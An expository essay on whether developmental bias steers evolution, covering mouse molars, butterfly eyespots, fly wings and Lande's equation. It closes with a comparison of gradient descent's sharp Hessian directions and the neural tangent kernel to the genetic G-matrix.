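A mouse has three molars on each side of its lower jaw, and they form from front to back. In *Predicting evolutionary patterns of mammalian teeth from development* (2007), Kathryn Kavanagh, Alistair Evans and Jukka Jernvall grew the developing teeth in dishes. When they cut the first molar away from the tissue behind it, the second and third molars started earlier and grew larger. So the first molar must normally hold back the ones behind it, while signals from the surrounding tissue promote their growth.

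Their model, the *inhibitory cascade*, treats the final sizes as a balance between these two influences. If a is the strength of activation and i the strength of inhibition, the size of the nth molar, relative to the first, is

1 + (n − 1)(a − i)/i

The second molar's size relative to the first is then a/i, and the third's is 2a/i − 1. If activation and inhibition are equal, all three teeth are the same size. If the second is 80% as large as the first, the third should be 60% as large, and if the second is half as large, the third should be missing. The second molar always makes up a third of the total area. This leaves little freedom, since the size of the second molar fixes that of the third, and the second can never be the largest.

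Kavanagh, Evans and Jernvall compared the formula with 29 species of mice, rats and their close relatives, and it predicted the proportions well. Species that ate plants tended to have larger back molars than those that ate animals. The researchers concluded that diet had driven the evolution of the teeth along a path that development favoured. Selection alone could also explain the pattern, because chewing forces change gradually along the jaw and a gradual change in tooth size might work best. But that would not explain why cutting the tissue alters the teeth as the model predicts.

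The rule's fit outside this group is mixed. Bears break the rule because their second lower molar is the largest, and voles often depart from it too. Evans and colleagues (2016) found that a version of the rule described the teeth of fossil human relatives well, but Charles Roseman and Lucas Delezene (2019) found that the model poorly predicted how molar sizes vary together in primates. Horta-Lacueva, Uller and colleagues (2025), in *Neural crest cell biology shapes lizard skull evolution across evolutionary time scales*, still credit models of tooth development with improving comparisons among both primates and rodents.

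Some of the model's apparent success may also be a statistical artifact. Researchers usually plot the sizes of the second and third molars after dividing both by the size of the first. An animal with an unusually small first molar will then score high on both measures, even if the three teeth vary independently. A correlation alone is therefore weak support, and the test should be whether the third molar is the size the formula predicts. The model seems to describe a strong tendency in some mammals, but others have evolved away from it.

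### Butterfly eyespots

Breeding experiments can directly test whether a population can evolve in a given direction. *Bicyclus anynana*, a brown African butterfly, has several eyespots on its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold outer ring. The eyespots all develop in the same way, and butterflies with one large eyespot tend to have other large ones. This suggests it would be hard to enlarge one eyespot and shrink another.

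In *Developmental constraints versus flexibility in morphological evolution* (2002), Patrícia Beldade, Kees Koops and Paul Brakefield bred butterflies for the sizes of two eyespots on the forewing. They selected some lines for eyespots that were both large or both small, and others for one large and one small. The sizes diverged within a few generations, and the lines eventually had combinations unlike any in the starting population. Beldade and colleagues concluded that selection, not internal constraint, plays the dominant part in shaping such patterns.

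In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (2008), Cerisse Allen and colleagues repeated the test with colour. When they selected for more black or more gold in two eyespots together, both changed quickly. When they tried to make one blacker and the other more golden, the eyespots did not diverge. In the starting population, colour was correlated between eyespots about as strongly as size was, so the correlations alone would not have predicted that colour and size would respond differently.

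The way eyespots develop may explain this. A small group of cells at the centre of each future eyespot sends out a signal that weakens with distance. The strength of this signal can vary from one eyespot to another, and it largely determines the eyespot's size. The colours depend on how the surrounding cells respond to different levels of the signal, and this response is much the same across the wing. In the 1990s, Antónia Monteiro and colleagues grafted wing tissue between butterflies from different selected lines, and their results support this account.

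In related species too, eyespots on the same wing often differ in size but seldom in colour composition. The breeding experiment makes it less likely that selection alone caused this, because Allen and colleagues bred for the missing combination and did not get it. Their experiment shows that the change is hard to make, but it used only the variation in one laboratory population over a limited number of generations. A rare mutation that changed the response in only one part of the wing might still separate the colours.

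### Stripes, spots and lizard skulls

Vertebrate skin patterns raise the same question of whether parts of a pattern can change separately. *Color patterns as a model for connecting developmental mechanisms to phenotypic evolution* (Weller, Kratochwil and Staps, 2026) distinguishes two ways of making a pattern. In *self-organisation*, local interactions between cells or molecules create regularly spaced spots or stripes. In *instruction*, an outside cue, such as a chemical gradient, tells cells where each part belongs. Mutations should usually change all the stripes together when a pattern self-organises. Under instruction, they can change one stripe without affecting the others, but adding many new stripes would be difficult. Most real patterns combine the two mechanisms.

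The main example is the coats of striped rodents. In the African striped mouse, a chemical gradient between back and belly guides a self-organising pattern of four stripes. A mathematical model of this process could produce four evenly spaced stripes or a pair low on each side, but not two stripes near the middle of the back with a single one on each flank. A survey of striped rodents found that the first two arrangements had each evolved several times and the third never had.

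The prediction is impressive because it specifies which pattern should be missing. But biologists have studied the mechanism in detail in only one of these species, and the third arrangement might be missing because it is poor camouflage. The model would have more support if mutant mice with many different coats also lacked that arrangement.

A model of self-organisation predicted that a cross between a trout with dark spots on a light skin and one with light spots on a dark skin would have a maze of winding lines, rather than a plain skin of intermediate shade. The hybrids did have this maze pattern. Weller and colleagues report that maze patterns are also more likely to evolve in groups of fish that include both kinds of spots.

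Some bones of a lizard's skull probably come from the *neural crest*, a population of embryonic cells that migrate through the body and also form pigment and nerve cells. The others come from a tissue called mesoderm. Horta-Lacueva and colleagues compared how fast the two groups of bones evolved, using scans of 62 common wall lizards, some from populations in which males have evolved stronger colours, larger heads and more aggressive behaviour. They attributed most of the change in skull shape to the neural crest bones. A single set of cells that affects colour, head shape and behaviour could let selection change all three quickly.

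Across 174 species of the same family, however, the neural crest bones evolved about a third more slowly than the others. Horta-Lacueva and colleagues suggest that the connections that allow rapid, coordinated change within a species make it harder for the skull to change independently over millions of years.

The evidence for slower evolution across the family is clearer than the evidence for faster change within the species. In wall lizards, the average difference in shape was 0.015 units for the neural crest bones and 0.012 for the others. Only the neural crest difference was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two groups of bones differ from each other. The bones also do different jobs, so selection on feeding or on protecting the brain might explain the difference in rates without any developmental bias.

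### What kind of evidence each case provides

Experiments on embryos show some of the forms development can produce, and breeding experiments show which changes a population can make from the variation it already has. Comparisons between species cover far more time but include only forms that survived, so separating the effects of development from those of selection requires understanding the developmental mechanism.

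| Case | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lost toes | A drug reproduces the differences between groups | One species tested in each group |
| Malformed embryos | Forms recur although they are harmful | The disturbances are unusually large |
| Extra toes and neck vertebrae | Variants arise often, but seldom become normal | The size of the harm is uncertain |
| Centipede legs | Even numbers are missing, and a mechanism partly explains why | No long breeding experiment |
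| Molars | An experiment led to a formula that other species can test | Several groups break the rule |
| Eyespots | Selection succeeds for size and fails for colour | One population, over a short time |
| Rodent stripes | A model identifies a pattern that never evolved | Mechanism known in detail in one species |
| Lizard skulls | Rates of evolution differ with embryonic origin | The bones also differ in function |

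## Does the variation available today predict where evolution goes?

Butterfly breeders managed to change the sizes of two eyespots independently, but not their colours, even though the two sizes were about as strongly correlated at the start as the two colours. This is a problem for biologists who want to forecast evolution, because the usual method, which uses an equation Russell Lande published in 1979, relies on such correlations.

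### Lande's equation

The equation gives the change in a population's average traits over one generation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait. The *selection gradient*, β, lists how steeply fitness rises with each trait while the others stay the same. G is the *G-matrix*, a table of the variation that parents pass on to their offspring. It contains the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly genes make the two traits vary together.

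Suppose that an animal's arm length and leg length each have a genetic variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.9. If β₁ is the selection on arms and β₂ the selection on legs, then

change in arms = 1 × β₁ + 0.9 × β₂

change in legs = 0.9 × β₁ + 1 × β₂

Selection for longer arms alone, (1, 0), produces a change of (1, 0.9). The legs lengthen almost as much as the arms, though longer legs bring no advantage, so the population moves about 42 degrees away from the direction selection favours. Selection for longer arms and shorter legs, (1, −1), produces a change of (0.1, −0.1), a tenth of what it would produce if the traits were uncorrelated.

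Selection for longer arms and longer legs, (1, 1), produces a change of (1.9, 1.9), nineteen times as large. The direction in which arms and legs lengthen together is this population's *line of least resistance*, the combination of traits with the most heritable variation. Development affects the equation through G, because parts whose growth is linked tend to vary together.

### One peak or several

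In *The adaptive landscape as a conceptual bridge between micro- and macroevolution*, Arnold, Pfrender and Jones (2001) explain the equation's long-term consequences with an *adaptive landscape*, a morphospace in which height represents a population's average fitness. Selection tends to move a population uphill, but the population usually follows a curved path because some directions have more genetic variation than others.

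Suppose the best arms would be 10 units longer than the current ones, the legs are already the best length, and G stays constant. Suppose also that the selection gradient in each generation is a tenth of the remaining distance to the peak. After ten generations, the arms have lengthened by 4.9 units and the legs by 3.9. The legs then shorten while the arms continue to lengthen, and after 300 generations both are within a quarter of a unit of their best lengths. The correlation has sent the population on a long detour without changing where it ends up.

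The outcome is different if the covariance is exactly 1, because no variation combines longer arms with shorter legs. Arms and legs each lengthen by 5 units and stop. Selection still favors longer arms, but selection for shorter legs exactly cancels this. Only a new kind of mutation could take the population closer to the peak.

Low variation can also have a permanent effect when there is more than one peak. Suppose there are equally high peaks at (5, 5) and (5, −5), and the population is at (0, 0). The slope points midway between them, along (1, 0), but the population moves along (1, 0.9), towards the first peak. It may do so even if the other peak is higher, because a slope of (1, −0.3), which leans towards the peak at (5, −5), still produces a change of (0.73, 0.6). As the population gets closer to the first peak, the slope increasingly points that way too.

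So whether scarce variation matters in the long run depends largely on the shape of the landscape, which biologists seldom know. But they can measure variation in living populations and compare it with the differences between species.

### Lines of least resistance

Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive radiation along genetic lines of least resistance*, made this comparison for threespine sticklebacks, small fish whose marine ancestors colonised lakes and rivers at the end of the last ice age. Schluter measured five traits in 67 families from a lake on Vancouver Island. A single combination of traits accounted for 71% of the genetic variance. It ranged from slender fish with narrow mouths and many long gill rakers (comb-like structures that strain food from water) to deep-bodied fish with wide mouths and few, short rakers.

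The main direction in which stickleback populations differed from one another was close to the direction of greatest genetic variance. The angle between them was 18 degrees, compared with an average of about 68 degrees expected for two unrelated directions.

Schluter then added published data on Galápagos finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice. The average angle was about 35 degrees, and species that had diverged in directions farther from their line of least resistance had generally diverged less. The two flycatchers, for example, differed in a direction far from that line, but only by a little. The data covered about four million years. The angle seemed to widen with time, as Lande's equation predicts for a single peak, but this trend was not statistically significant.

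Scarce variation would explain these results, but Schluter could not rule out that selection produced both the variation and the differences between species. In a lake, plankton and bottom-living prey each favour a different combination of mouth and gill rakers. Selection for these combinations could make the traits vary together within a population and later make two species diverge in the same direction.

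Another possible explanation is *genetic drift*, the random change that occurs when some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. Arnold and colleagues show that on a flat landscape, where selection has no effect, populations drift apart mostly in the directions with the most genetic variance. Drift is unlikely to explain the finches, whose beaks and bodies fieldworkers have repeatedly seen change under selection. But because drift can also produce a match between variation and divergence, the match alone does not show that variation limited adaptation.

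### Measuring what development tends to produce

The G-matrix is also an imperfect measure of developmental bias, because selection has already removed some of the variants that development produced. Biologists therefore use two other measures.

To measure the effects of new mutations, researchers keep many small, inbred lines of animals in conditions where selection can remove few mutations, then measure how the lines have come to differ. This is a modest version of Alberch's thought experiment. The results go into a table called the M-matrix, which is similar to the G-matrix. The M-matrix reflects uneven mutation as well as development.

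The other measure is the small, random difference between an animal's left and right sides. Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, point out that both sides have the same genes and grow in the same environment, so any difference between them must come from accidents during development. If the position of one wing vein often differs between left and right while another's hardly ever does, development can change the first more easily.

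In fruit-fly wings, the effects of accidents during a single animal's development resemble the effects of mutations. *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships* (Saito, Tsuboi and Takahashi, 2025) compared left-right asymmetry in one species with the effects of mutations in a close relative. Asymmetry accounted for 83% to 95% of the variation in how much mutation changed wing shape in different directions. Accidents and mutations both act through the same developmental process, which apparently responds to them in much the same way.

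### Fly wings over 185 million years

Fly wings suit this kind of study because they are flat and their veins cross at points that researchers can locate in almost every species. *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution* (Houle, Bolstad and colleagues, 2017) draws on measurements of more than 50,000 wings from the fruit-fly family. The aspects of wing shape that mutation altered most had also diverged most between species.

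Rohner and Berger's 2023 study examined black scavenger flies, whose ancestors separated from those of fruit flies about 64 million years ago. Asymmetry in one species accounted for 77% of the differences in how far wings had evolved in different directions within its family, and for 38% in the fruit-fly family, which is still high for such distant relatives.

Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to 933 species and 185 million years of evolution. They measured many of the wings from drawings in old identification manuals, after a check on 19 species showed that drawings and photographs gave nearly the same measurements. In each of ten independent directions of wing shape, they compared the variation produced by mutation or asymmetry with the differences among fly families. The correlation was 0.89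 for mutation and 0.87 for asymmetry.

These correlations concern how much wings evolved in each of ten directions. They don't show whether a given vein would move towards the tip of the wing or away from it, so nobody could use them to predict the wing of a particular species. Divergence also increased less than proportionally with mutation, since a direction in which mutation produced ten times as much variance had about four and a half times as much variance among families. Even so, it is surprising that measurements on one or two living species match such old differences at all.

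### Why did wings evolve so slowly?

Wings evolved much more slowly than they should have if variation had been the limit, which counts against the obvious explanation that they evolved where mutation supplied variation and stayed the same where it did not. Under drift alone, the variance among lineages should grow each generation by twice the variance that mutation adds. Rohner and Berger calculated that the actual variance among families was about 10,000 times smaller than drift would produce. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical difference between families was about a hundred times smaller. They assumed one generation a year, but many flies have several, so the true gap is probably larger.

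Mutation therefore supplied far more variation than evolution used, even in the directions where it supplied least. Rohner and Berger also found that wings did not evolve faster in periods when they were changing in developmentally variable directions. Wings should have evolved faster in those periods if a shortage of variation had been limiting their evolution.

Stabilizing selection most likely kept wings from diverging. It could act on the wings themselves or on harmful side effects of the mutations that alter them. Rohner and Berger looked for such side effects in 71 lines of a black scavenger fly and found no link between wing shape and survival, development speed, lifespan, body size or early reproduction. They acknowledge that their experiment could have missed a weak link.

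Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, did find selection against unusual wings. They let individual fruit flies compete for mates in vials and counted the offspring of 1,806 flies whose wings they had measured. Flies with unusual wings left fewer offspring, and the effect was about ten times stronger in males. Rohner and Berger may have missed this selection because their reproductive data came from females. Flight matters little in a vial, and flies that lacked certain cross-veins did no worse than others. Brändén and De Lisle therefore think selection acts on side effects of the mutations, not on the wings themselves.

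They next calculated how far wings would diverge under drift and selection of this strength. The result matched the real fruit-fly family if the population had an effective size of about 140 breeding flies, with an upper limit near 5,000. Some estimates for wild flies are this low, but others exceed a million. In a population that large, the measured selection would have kept wings even more alike than they are, unless the best wing shape changed over time. Stabilizing selection can therefore easily account for the slow rate of divergence. However, Brändén and De Lisle say it cannot explain why wings vary more in some directions than in others, and they think development probably plays the main role in that pattern.

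*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) uses a computer model to show how the two could work together. Cai simulated populations of 500 flies for 20,000 generations, using the mutational effects that Houle and colleagues had measured. Selection acted only on wing size, but many mutations that changed size also changed shape. Selection removed these mutations, which slowed the evolution of shape about a hundredfold. The model reproduces the match with mutation, since shape still diverged most in the directions that mutation altered most, but its slowdown is well short of 10,000-fold. It also assumes that the effects of mutation stay constant, which may not hold over 185 million years.

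In Cai's model, development influences the direction of evolution and selection limits its speed. Rohner and Berger prefer the explanation that selection also shaped development, so that wings now vary most easily in the directions that selection has long favoured or tolerated. They note that wing shape changes with size in a similar way across many flies, and that this change may matter for flight. But when they removed the effect of size, the correlations fell only to 0.82 for mutation and 0.79 for asymmetry, so selection for the right shape at each size can't be the main reason for the match.

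Saito and colleagues also argue that long-term evolution shaped development. In their data, asymmetry within individual flies predicted 40 million years of divergence better than genetic variation predicted differences between populations of one species. They reason that if variation had caused the divergence, the link should weaken with each step from the individual to the species. However, they acknowledge that they measured asymmetry and long-term divergence most precisely, which weakens the argument. More precise measurements of the populations might have revealed a stronger link there too.

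### Beetle legs over 100 generations

If scarce variation guides evolution, its influence should be clearest over short periods, before populations have had time to complete their detours. The evidence from scavenger flies is mixed. Their wings differ between northern and southern populations, probably because of climate, but these differences aligned only moderately with the directions in which development tends to vary the wings.

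*Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation* (Rohner, 2025) tested the idea on the bull-headed dung beetle. People accidentally brought this Mediterranean species to the southeastern United States in the 1970s, and it has since spread north. Females dig breeding tunnels with shovel-like front legs, which are broader in northern populations. This difference evolved within 80 to 100 generations, and it is at least partly genetic because it persists when beetles from different places are raised in the same laboratory conditions.

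Rohner measured asymmetry in the front legs of 434 female beetles as a measure of developmental variability. Directions with more asymmetry also had more genetic variation, with a correlation of 0.87. But the difference between northern and southern beetles was about 80 degrees from the direction of greatest developmental variability, no closer than expected by chance. It did not follow the main directions of genetic variation either.

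Lande's equation allows for this, because having little variation in a direction slows evolution that way but doesn't prevent it. In the example of arms and legs, selection ten times as strong would make up for having a tenth of the variation. An existing response to cold may also have helped the beetles. Their legs grow broader when they develop in the cold, and Rohner suggests that evolution may have modified this response instead of producing a new one.

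The study covers one trait along one climatic gradient, and failing to find a match does not prove that development had no influence. But together with the fly wing results, it counts against the idea that a simple shortage of variation constrains evolution. Such a shortage should affect the first hundred generations more than the next hundred million years, and the evidence so far looks more like the reverse.

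### Can development change the end point?

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, argues that development helps determine where long-term evolution ends up, and not only the route, as it would if there were a single peak and some variation in every direction. The argument uses a mathematical framework called *evo-devo dynamics*, which tracks genotype and phenotype together. Because development links the two, most combinations of them cannot exist, and those that can exist form a path across the adaptive landscape. A population can move only along this path, and it stops at the path's highest point even if the landscape has a higher peak elsewhere.

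For example, suppose that a beetle's genes determine how much effort y it puts into growing a horn of length x. The ideal would be a horn of length 4 that took no effort, and fitness falls as beetles get further from it:

fitness = constant − (x − 4)² − y²

If development makes the horn's length x = 1 + y, where y is effort, fitness is highest when y = 1.5, and the population ends up with horns of length 2.5. If a change in development makes each unit of effort add twice as much horn, so that x = 1 + 2y, fitness is highest when y = 1.2, and the horns end up with length 3.4. The population stops in a different place even though the landscape and its peak are the same.

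The disagreement with the older picture is partly about which variables to plot. If a biologist plotted fitness against effort alone, the population would reach an ordinary peak in both cases, and the change in development would count as a change in the landscape. The framework is still useful because it shows how variation changes as a population evolves. A G-matrix measured today may show variation in every direction of body form, but the population may not be able to keep evolving in all of them. In González-Forero's mathematics, some direction in the combined space of genotype and phenotype always has zero variation. As a result, where a population ends up can depend on where it started, however long it evolves.

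González-Forero applied the framework to the human brain, which roughly tripled in size over four million years. In the model, individuals use skills stored in the brain to obtain energy and divide it among growing the brain, the reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Survival does not depend on brain size, and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries. Larger brains therefore have no direct advantage, but they evolve when food is hard to obtain and individuals keep benefiting from learning. Under those conditions, genotypes that produce more follicles later in life also produce larger brains. By changing how individuals obtain food and how much they gain from learning, González-Forero reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of our own species and six of its relatives and ancestors.

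*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that three of the model's 26 parameters, which describe how individuals spend their time obtaining energy, were chosen to fit adult brain and body sizes. This makes the model's match to those sizes less impressive than it first appears. The simulated evolution of those sizes is a better test, and the results are mixed. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles, while the brain of *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its full size hundreds of thousands of years too early. The absence of direct selection on the brain is also an assumption of the model rather than a finding. The model shows that development could have enlarged the brain as a by-product of selection for fertility, but it is not yet good evidence that this happened.

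## Does gradient descent have easy directions of its own?

Lande's equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, multiplies the slope of fitness, β, by a matrix of heritable variation, G. Training also follows a slope, and both Vanchurin and Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, describe Lande's equation as a form of gradient ascent. If training finds some changes easier than others, the bias should come from whatever takes the place of G.

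The basic rule, w′ = w − η∇L(w), multiplies the slope for every weight by the same number, η, so the rule itself favours no direction. A population that evolved this way would vary equally in every direction, matching the isotropic expectation. Any bias must therefore come from the shape of the loss or from the way weights produce outputs.

### The directions in which the loss curves most

One can picture the loss as a valley with steep walls and a gently descending floor. The slope changes quickly across the valley and slowly along it. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives this rate of change, or curvature, for every direction in weight space. Its *eigenvectors* are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each has an *eigenvalue*, the amount of stretching, which here measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. In networks that classify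 inputs, a few eigenvalues are usually far larger than the rest, about as many as there are classes.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained networks, the smallest with about 90,000 weights, to sort handwritten digits and small photographs into ten classes each. They measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay in the ten sharpest directions. The share was small at first but rose close to 100% early in training. The space spanned by these ten directions changed little after the first hundred or so steps, while the space spanned by the next ten kept changing.

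These ten directions look like training's lines of least resistance, and Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen almost entirely within them. A small gradient step lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. If nearly all of that length lies in these ten directions, steps confined to them should lower the loss nearly as much as ordinary steps.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested whether learning depends on the sharp directions and found that it does not. They trained networks normally until the gradient lay mostly in those directions, then either kept only that part of each step or removed it. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the sharp part, but it fell as fast as in normal training when they removed that part, even though this took away most of each step. The result was the same for a simple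 digit recogniser, a network for photographs and a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) that classified sentences from film reviews. The networks still had plenty to learn at the switch. For example, the one for photographs classified only about 53% of its training images correctly.

Later experiments support this. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several workers train copies of a network in parallel and regularly average the copies. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the step size in the sharp directions barely affected how fast the loss fell, while changing it in the flat directions had a large effect.

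### Why the gradient can be a poor guide

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that depends on only two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The slope is 1000x in the sharp direction and y in the flat one. Training soon brings x close to zero, but each random sample of data pushes it slightly away again. Suppose x is 0.01 and y is still 1. The slopes are then 10 and 1, so 99% of the gradient's squared length lies in the sharp direction. But x adds only 0.05 to the loss, while y adds 0.5. A step along x mostly corrects an error that the next sample will recreate, and only steps along y make lasting progress.

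If sampling noise is the cause, the gradient should stop pointing in the sharp directions when each step uses all the data. Song and colleagues switched to all the data midway through training, and the gradient turned away from the sharp directions almost at once. It turned back when they returned to random samples.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out which step sizes cause the problem when the loss is shaped like a bowl. Take a single direction with curvature λ, let c be the distance from the lowest point, and let κ² be the variance of the noise in the slope. A step along this direction lowers the loss on average only if

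η < 2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²)

For example, suppose the noise variance is 9 in each of two directions. In the sharp direction, where λ = 100 and c = 0.03, movement lowers the loss on average only if the step size is below 0.01. In the flat direction, where λ = 1 and c = 1, the limit is 0.2. With a step size of 0.015, movement in the sharp direction therefore raises the loss on average and movement in the flat direction lowers it, even though 90% of the gradient's squared length is in the sharp direction.

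Deng and colleagues proved that such a range of step sizes exists whenever the two sets of directions differ enough in curvature, unless the gradient lies almost entirely in the sharp ones. The proof does not cover real networks, whose losses resemble a bowl only locally. But together with the experiment on sampling noise, the proof is good evidence that the gradient's direction was misleading.

The sharp directions still help early progress and stability, although most of the later learning happens in other directions. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, repeated the experiment and switched at different times. When they confined a digit recogniser to the sharp directions after 30 steps, it kept improving until about step 50, and training without those directions was slower then. Later in training, removing the sharp directions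 often made the loss blow up at larger step sizes, because the curvature kept rising instead of levelling off. In one set of runs on photographs, the networks that did best on new images gave the sharp directions relatively more weight.

### Inverse curvature

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, proposes a counterpart to G that is large where the loss is flat. Frank writes one step of evolution or learning as

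Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ lists the average traits of a population or the weights of a network. The force f is usually the slope of performance, and the metric M is a matrix that rescales it. The bias b includes effects such as momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, and ξ is random noise. The equation becomes Lande's equation if M is the matrix of variances and covariances among traits, f is the selection gradient, and b and ξ are zero.

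Newton's method, a technique for finding the lowest point of a function, also has this form. Its M is the inverse of the Hessian, so it takes long steps where the loss is flat and short ones where it curves sharply. Frank links this to evolution by noting that a narrow distribution has a sharply curved peak. Low variance goes with high curvature, so a table of variances can be read as a kind of inverse curvature.

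In the example with two weights, Newton's method divides the slope 1000x by 1000 and the slope y by 1. The resulting step, (−x, −y), removes both errors at once, so neither direction is easier than the other. If ordinary training worked like this, its M would cancel the unevenness we are looking for.

Ordinary training does not use the inverse Hessian, because it requires too much computation for a large network. For plain gradient descent, Frank's M is again the same number for every weight. Adam, a widely used variant, adjusts the step for each weight using that weight's recent slopes, which captures only part of the curvature. Engineers also choose M, whereas a population has to evolve with the variation it has. Frank points out that strong selection can even use up the variation in the direction it favours.

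Grimmer objects that Frank's law can classify an algorithm without showing that any evolutionary process would produce it. Grimmer starts from an asexual population and derives how much random drift must accompany each step. With that drift added, SGD faithfully simulates evolution, but Adam does so only if its momentum term is also changed. The objection seems right because Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The fact that evolution and training both fit the law is therefore not evidence that they share a bias.

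### The tangent kernel

Selection acts on phenotypes, and a neural network's counterpart to a phenotype is the function it computes. The matrix that corresponds to G should therefore describe changes in the network's outputs. Even if training treats all weights alike, some changes in the weights may alter the outputs a lot and others not at all.

Let f now be the list of a network's outputs on its training examples, and let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. A small change Δw in the weights then changes the outputs by

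Δf = JΔw

The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs. By the chain rule, its slope with respect to the weights is Jᵀ∇L(f), where ∇L(f) is its slope with respect to the outputs and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. A step of gradient descent is therefore

Δw = −ηJᵀ∇L(f)

Putting this into the first equation gives

Δf = −ηJJᵀ∇L(f) = −ηK∇L(f)

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the *tangent kernel*, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. When the steps are very small, the outputs change at a rate equal to minus the kernel times the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) gives the same derivation.

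This has the form of Lande's equation, with a minus sign because training lowers the loss while selection raises fitness. If the entry of K for two training examples is large, a step that raises the output on one tends to raise it on the other, much as a genetic covariance makes legs lengthen when selection favours longer arms.

The resemblance goes beyond the form of the equation. In Vanchurin's mathematics, the covariance of traits is JcJᵀ, where c is the covariance of the genotypes and J records how traits respond to genetic changes. If genotypes vary equally and independently in every direction, this covariance is a multiple of JJᵀ, which is the form of a network's kernel. One could therefore estimate the kernel by making many copies of the network, adding tiny random changes to their weights and recording how the outputs vary together. Biologists estimate the M-matrix from inbred lines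 in a similar way.

The kernel also adds a bias to training that doesn't come from the loss. At any given moment, K depends on the network's design, its current weights and the inputs, while the correct answers affect only ∇L(f), the counterpart of selection.

### An easy error and a hard one

Suppose a network is trained on two photographs, and its kernel has the same entries as the G-matrix for arms and legs, with 1 for each photograph and 0.9 for the pair. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors, so that the slope at each output is its error. The kernel has two eigenvectors. In the one with eigenvalue 1.9, both outputs are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. In the one with eigenvalue 0.1, one output is too high and the other is too low by the same amount.

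If K stays constant, each step multiplies an error with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. With a step size η of 0.5, each step shrinks the shared error to 5% of its size and the opposite error to 95%. After 20 steps the shared error is negligible, but 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the opposite error remains. Reducing the opposite error to 1% takes about 90 steps. The same calculation with a smaller step produced the long detour of the arms and legs.

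An error with an eigenvalue of zero would never shrink, just as selection could not lengthen the arms while shortening the legs when their covariance was exactly 1.

### Smooth patterns before fine ones

The same reasoning helps explain why networks often learn the broad shape of a curve before its ripples. A network's outputs on nearby inputs usually depend on the weights in similar ways, so the kernel's entries for those pairs of inputs are large. A step that corrects the output on one input also reduces the error on its neighbours if they need the same correction, but increases it if they need the opposite one.

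For example, suppose four inputs are evenly spaced around a circle, and the kernel is 1 for each input with itself, 0.4 for neighbours and 0 for opposite inputs. An error that is the same at all four inputs has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8, while one that alternates between too high and too low has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, ten steps remove practically all of the uniform error but leave 35% of the alternating one.

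*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calls this faster learning of patterns with large eigenvalues *spectral bias*. Which patterns count as smooth depends on the kernel. Two photographs are close under the kernel if the network's outputs for them respond similarly to changes in the weights, which need not match how similar their pixels are. A network with a different design may therefore learn different patterns easily.

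The order affects the result if training stops early. In this example, a run that ended after ten steps would have the broad pattern right and much of the fine pattern wrong, even though the loss penalises both errors equally.

### Why the sharp directions looked right

The kernel also explains what Gur-Ari and colleagues saw. When the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the Hessian is the sum of JᵀJ, called the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, and a second part that depends on the remaining errors and on how the outputs curve as the weights change. Zakarin and Singh found that the second part was much smaller than the first in their networks.

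JᵀJ describes directions in the space of weights, while the kernel, JJᵀ, describes patterns of outputs. But they have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If JJᵀu = λu, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu)

so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix with the same eigenvalue. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) concludes that, while the kernel stays fixed, these eigenvalues control how the outputs change in the short term.

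The sharpest directions in the space of weights therefore correspond to the patterns of outputs that the network learns fastest. Gur-Ari and colleagues found directions that are easy, but a network soon finishes learning the corresponding patterns. By the time Song and colleagues confined training to those directions, little was left there except noise. The brief early progress that Zakarin and Singh observed fits this explanation. The match between the eigenvalues is exact only for squared loss. Gur-Ari and colleagues mostly used another common loss, for which the Gauss-Newton matrix has an extra factor that changes with the outputs.

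Ten directions are too few for training, but most of the others may be unnecessary. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, studied a digit recogniser with 4,810 weights. They calculated how a slight change in the starting weights would affect the final ones. In about 3,000 directions, training left the change almost unchanged. Such changes had almost no effect on how the network classified digits, though they did affect its outputs on images of random noise. Training confined to these directions failed unless the researchers let it use about 4,000 directions in all. By contrast, about 300 directions in which training partly cancelled the initial change were enough for effective learning.

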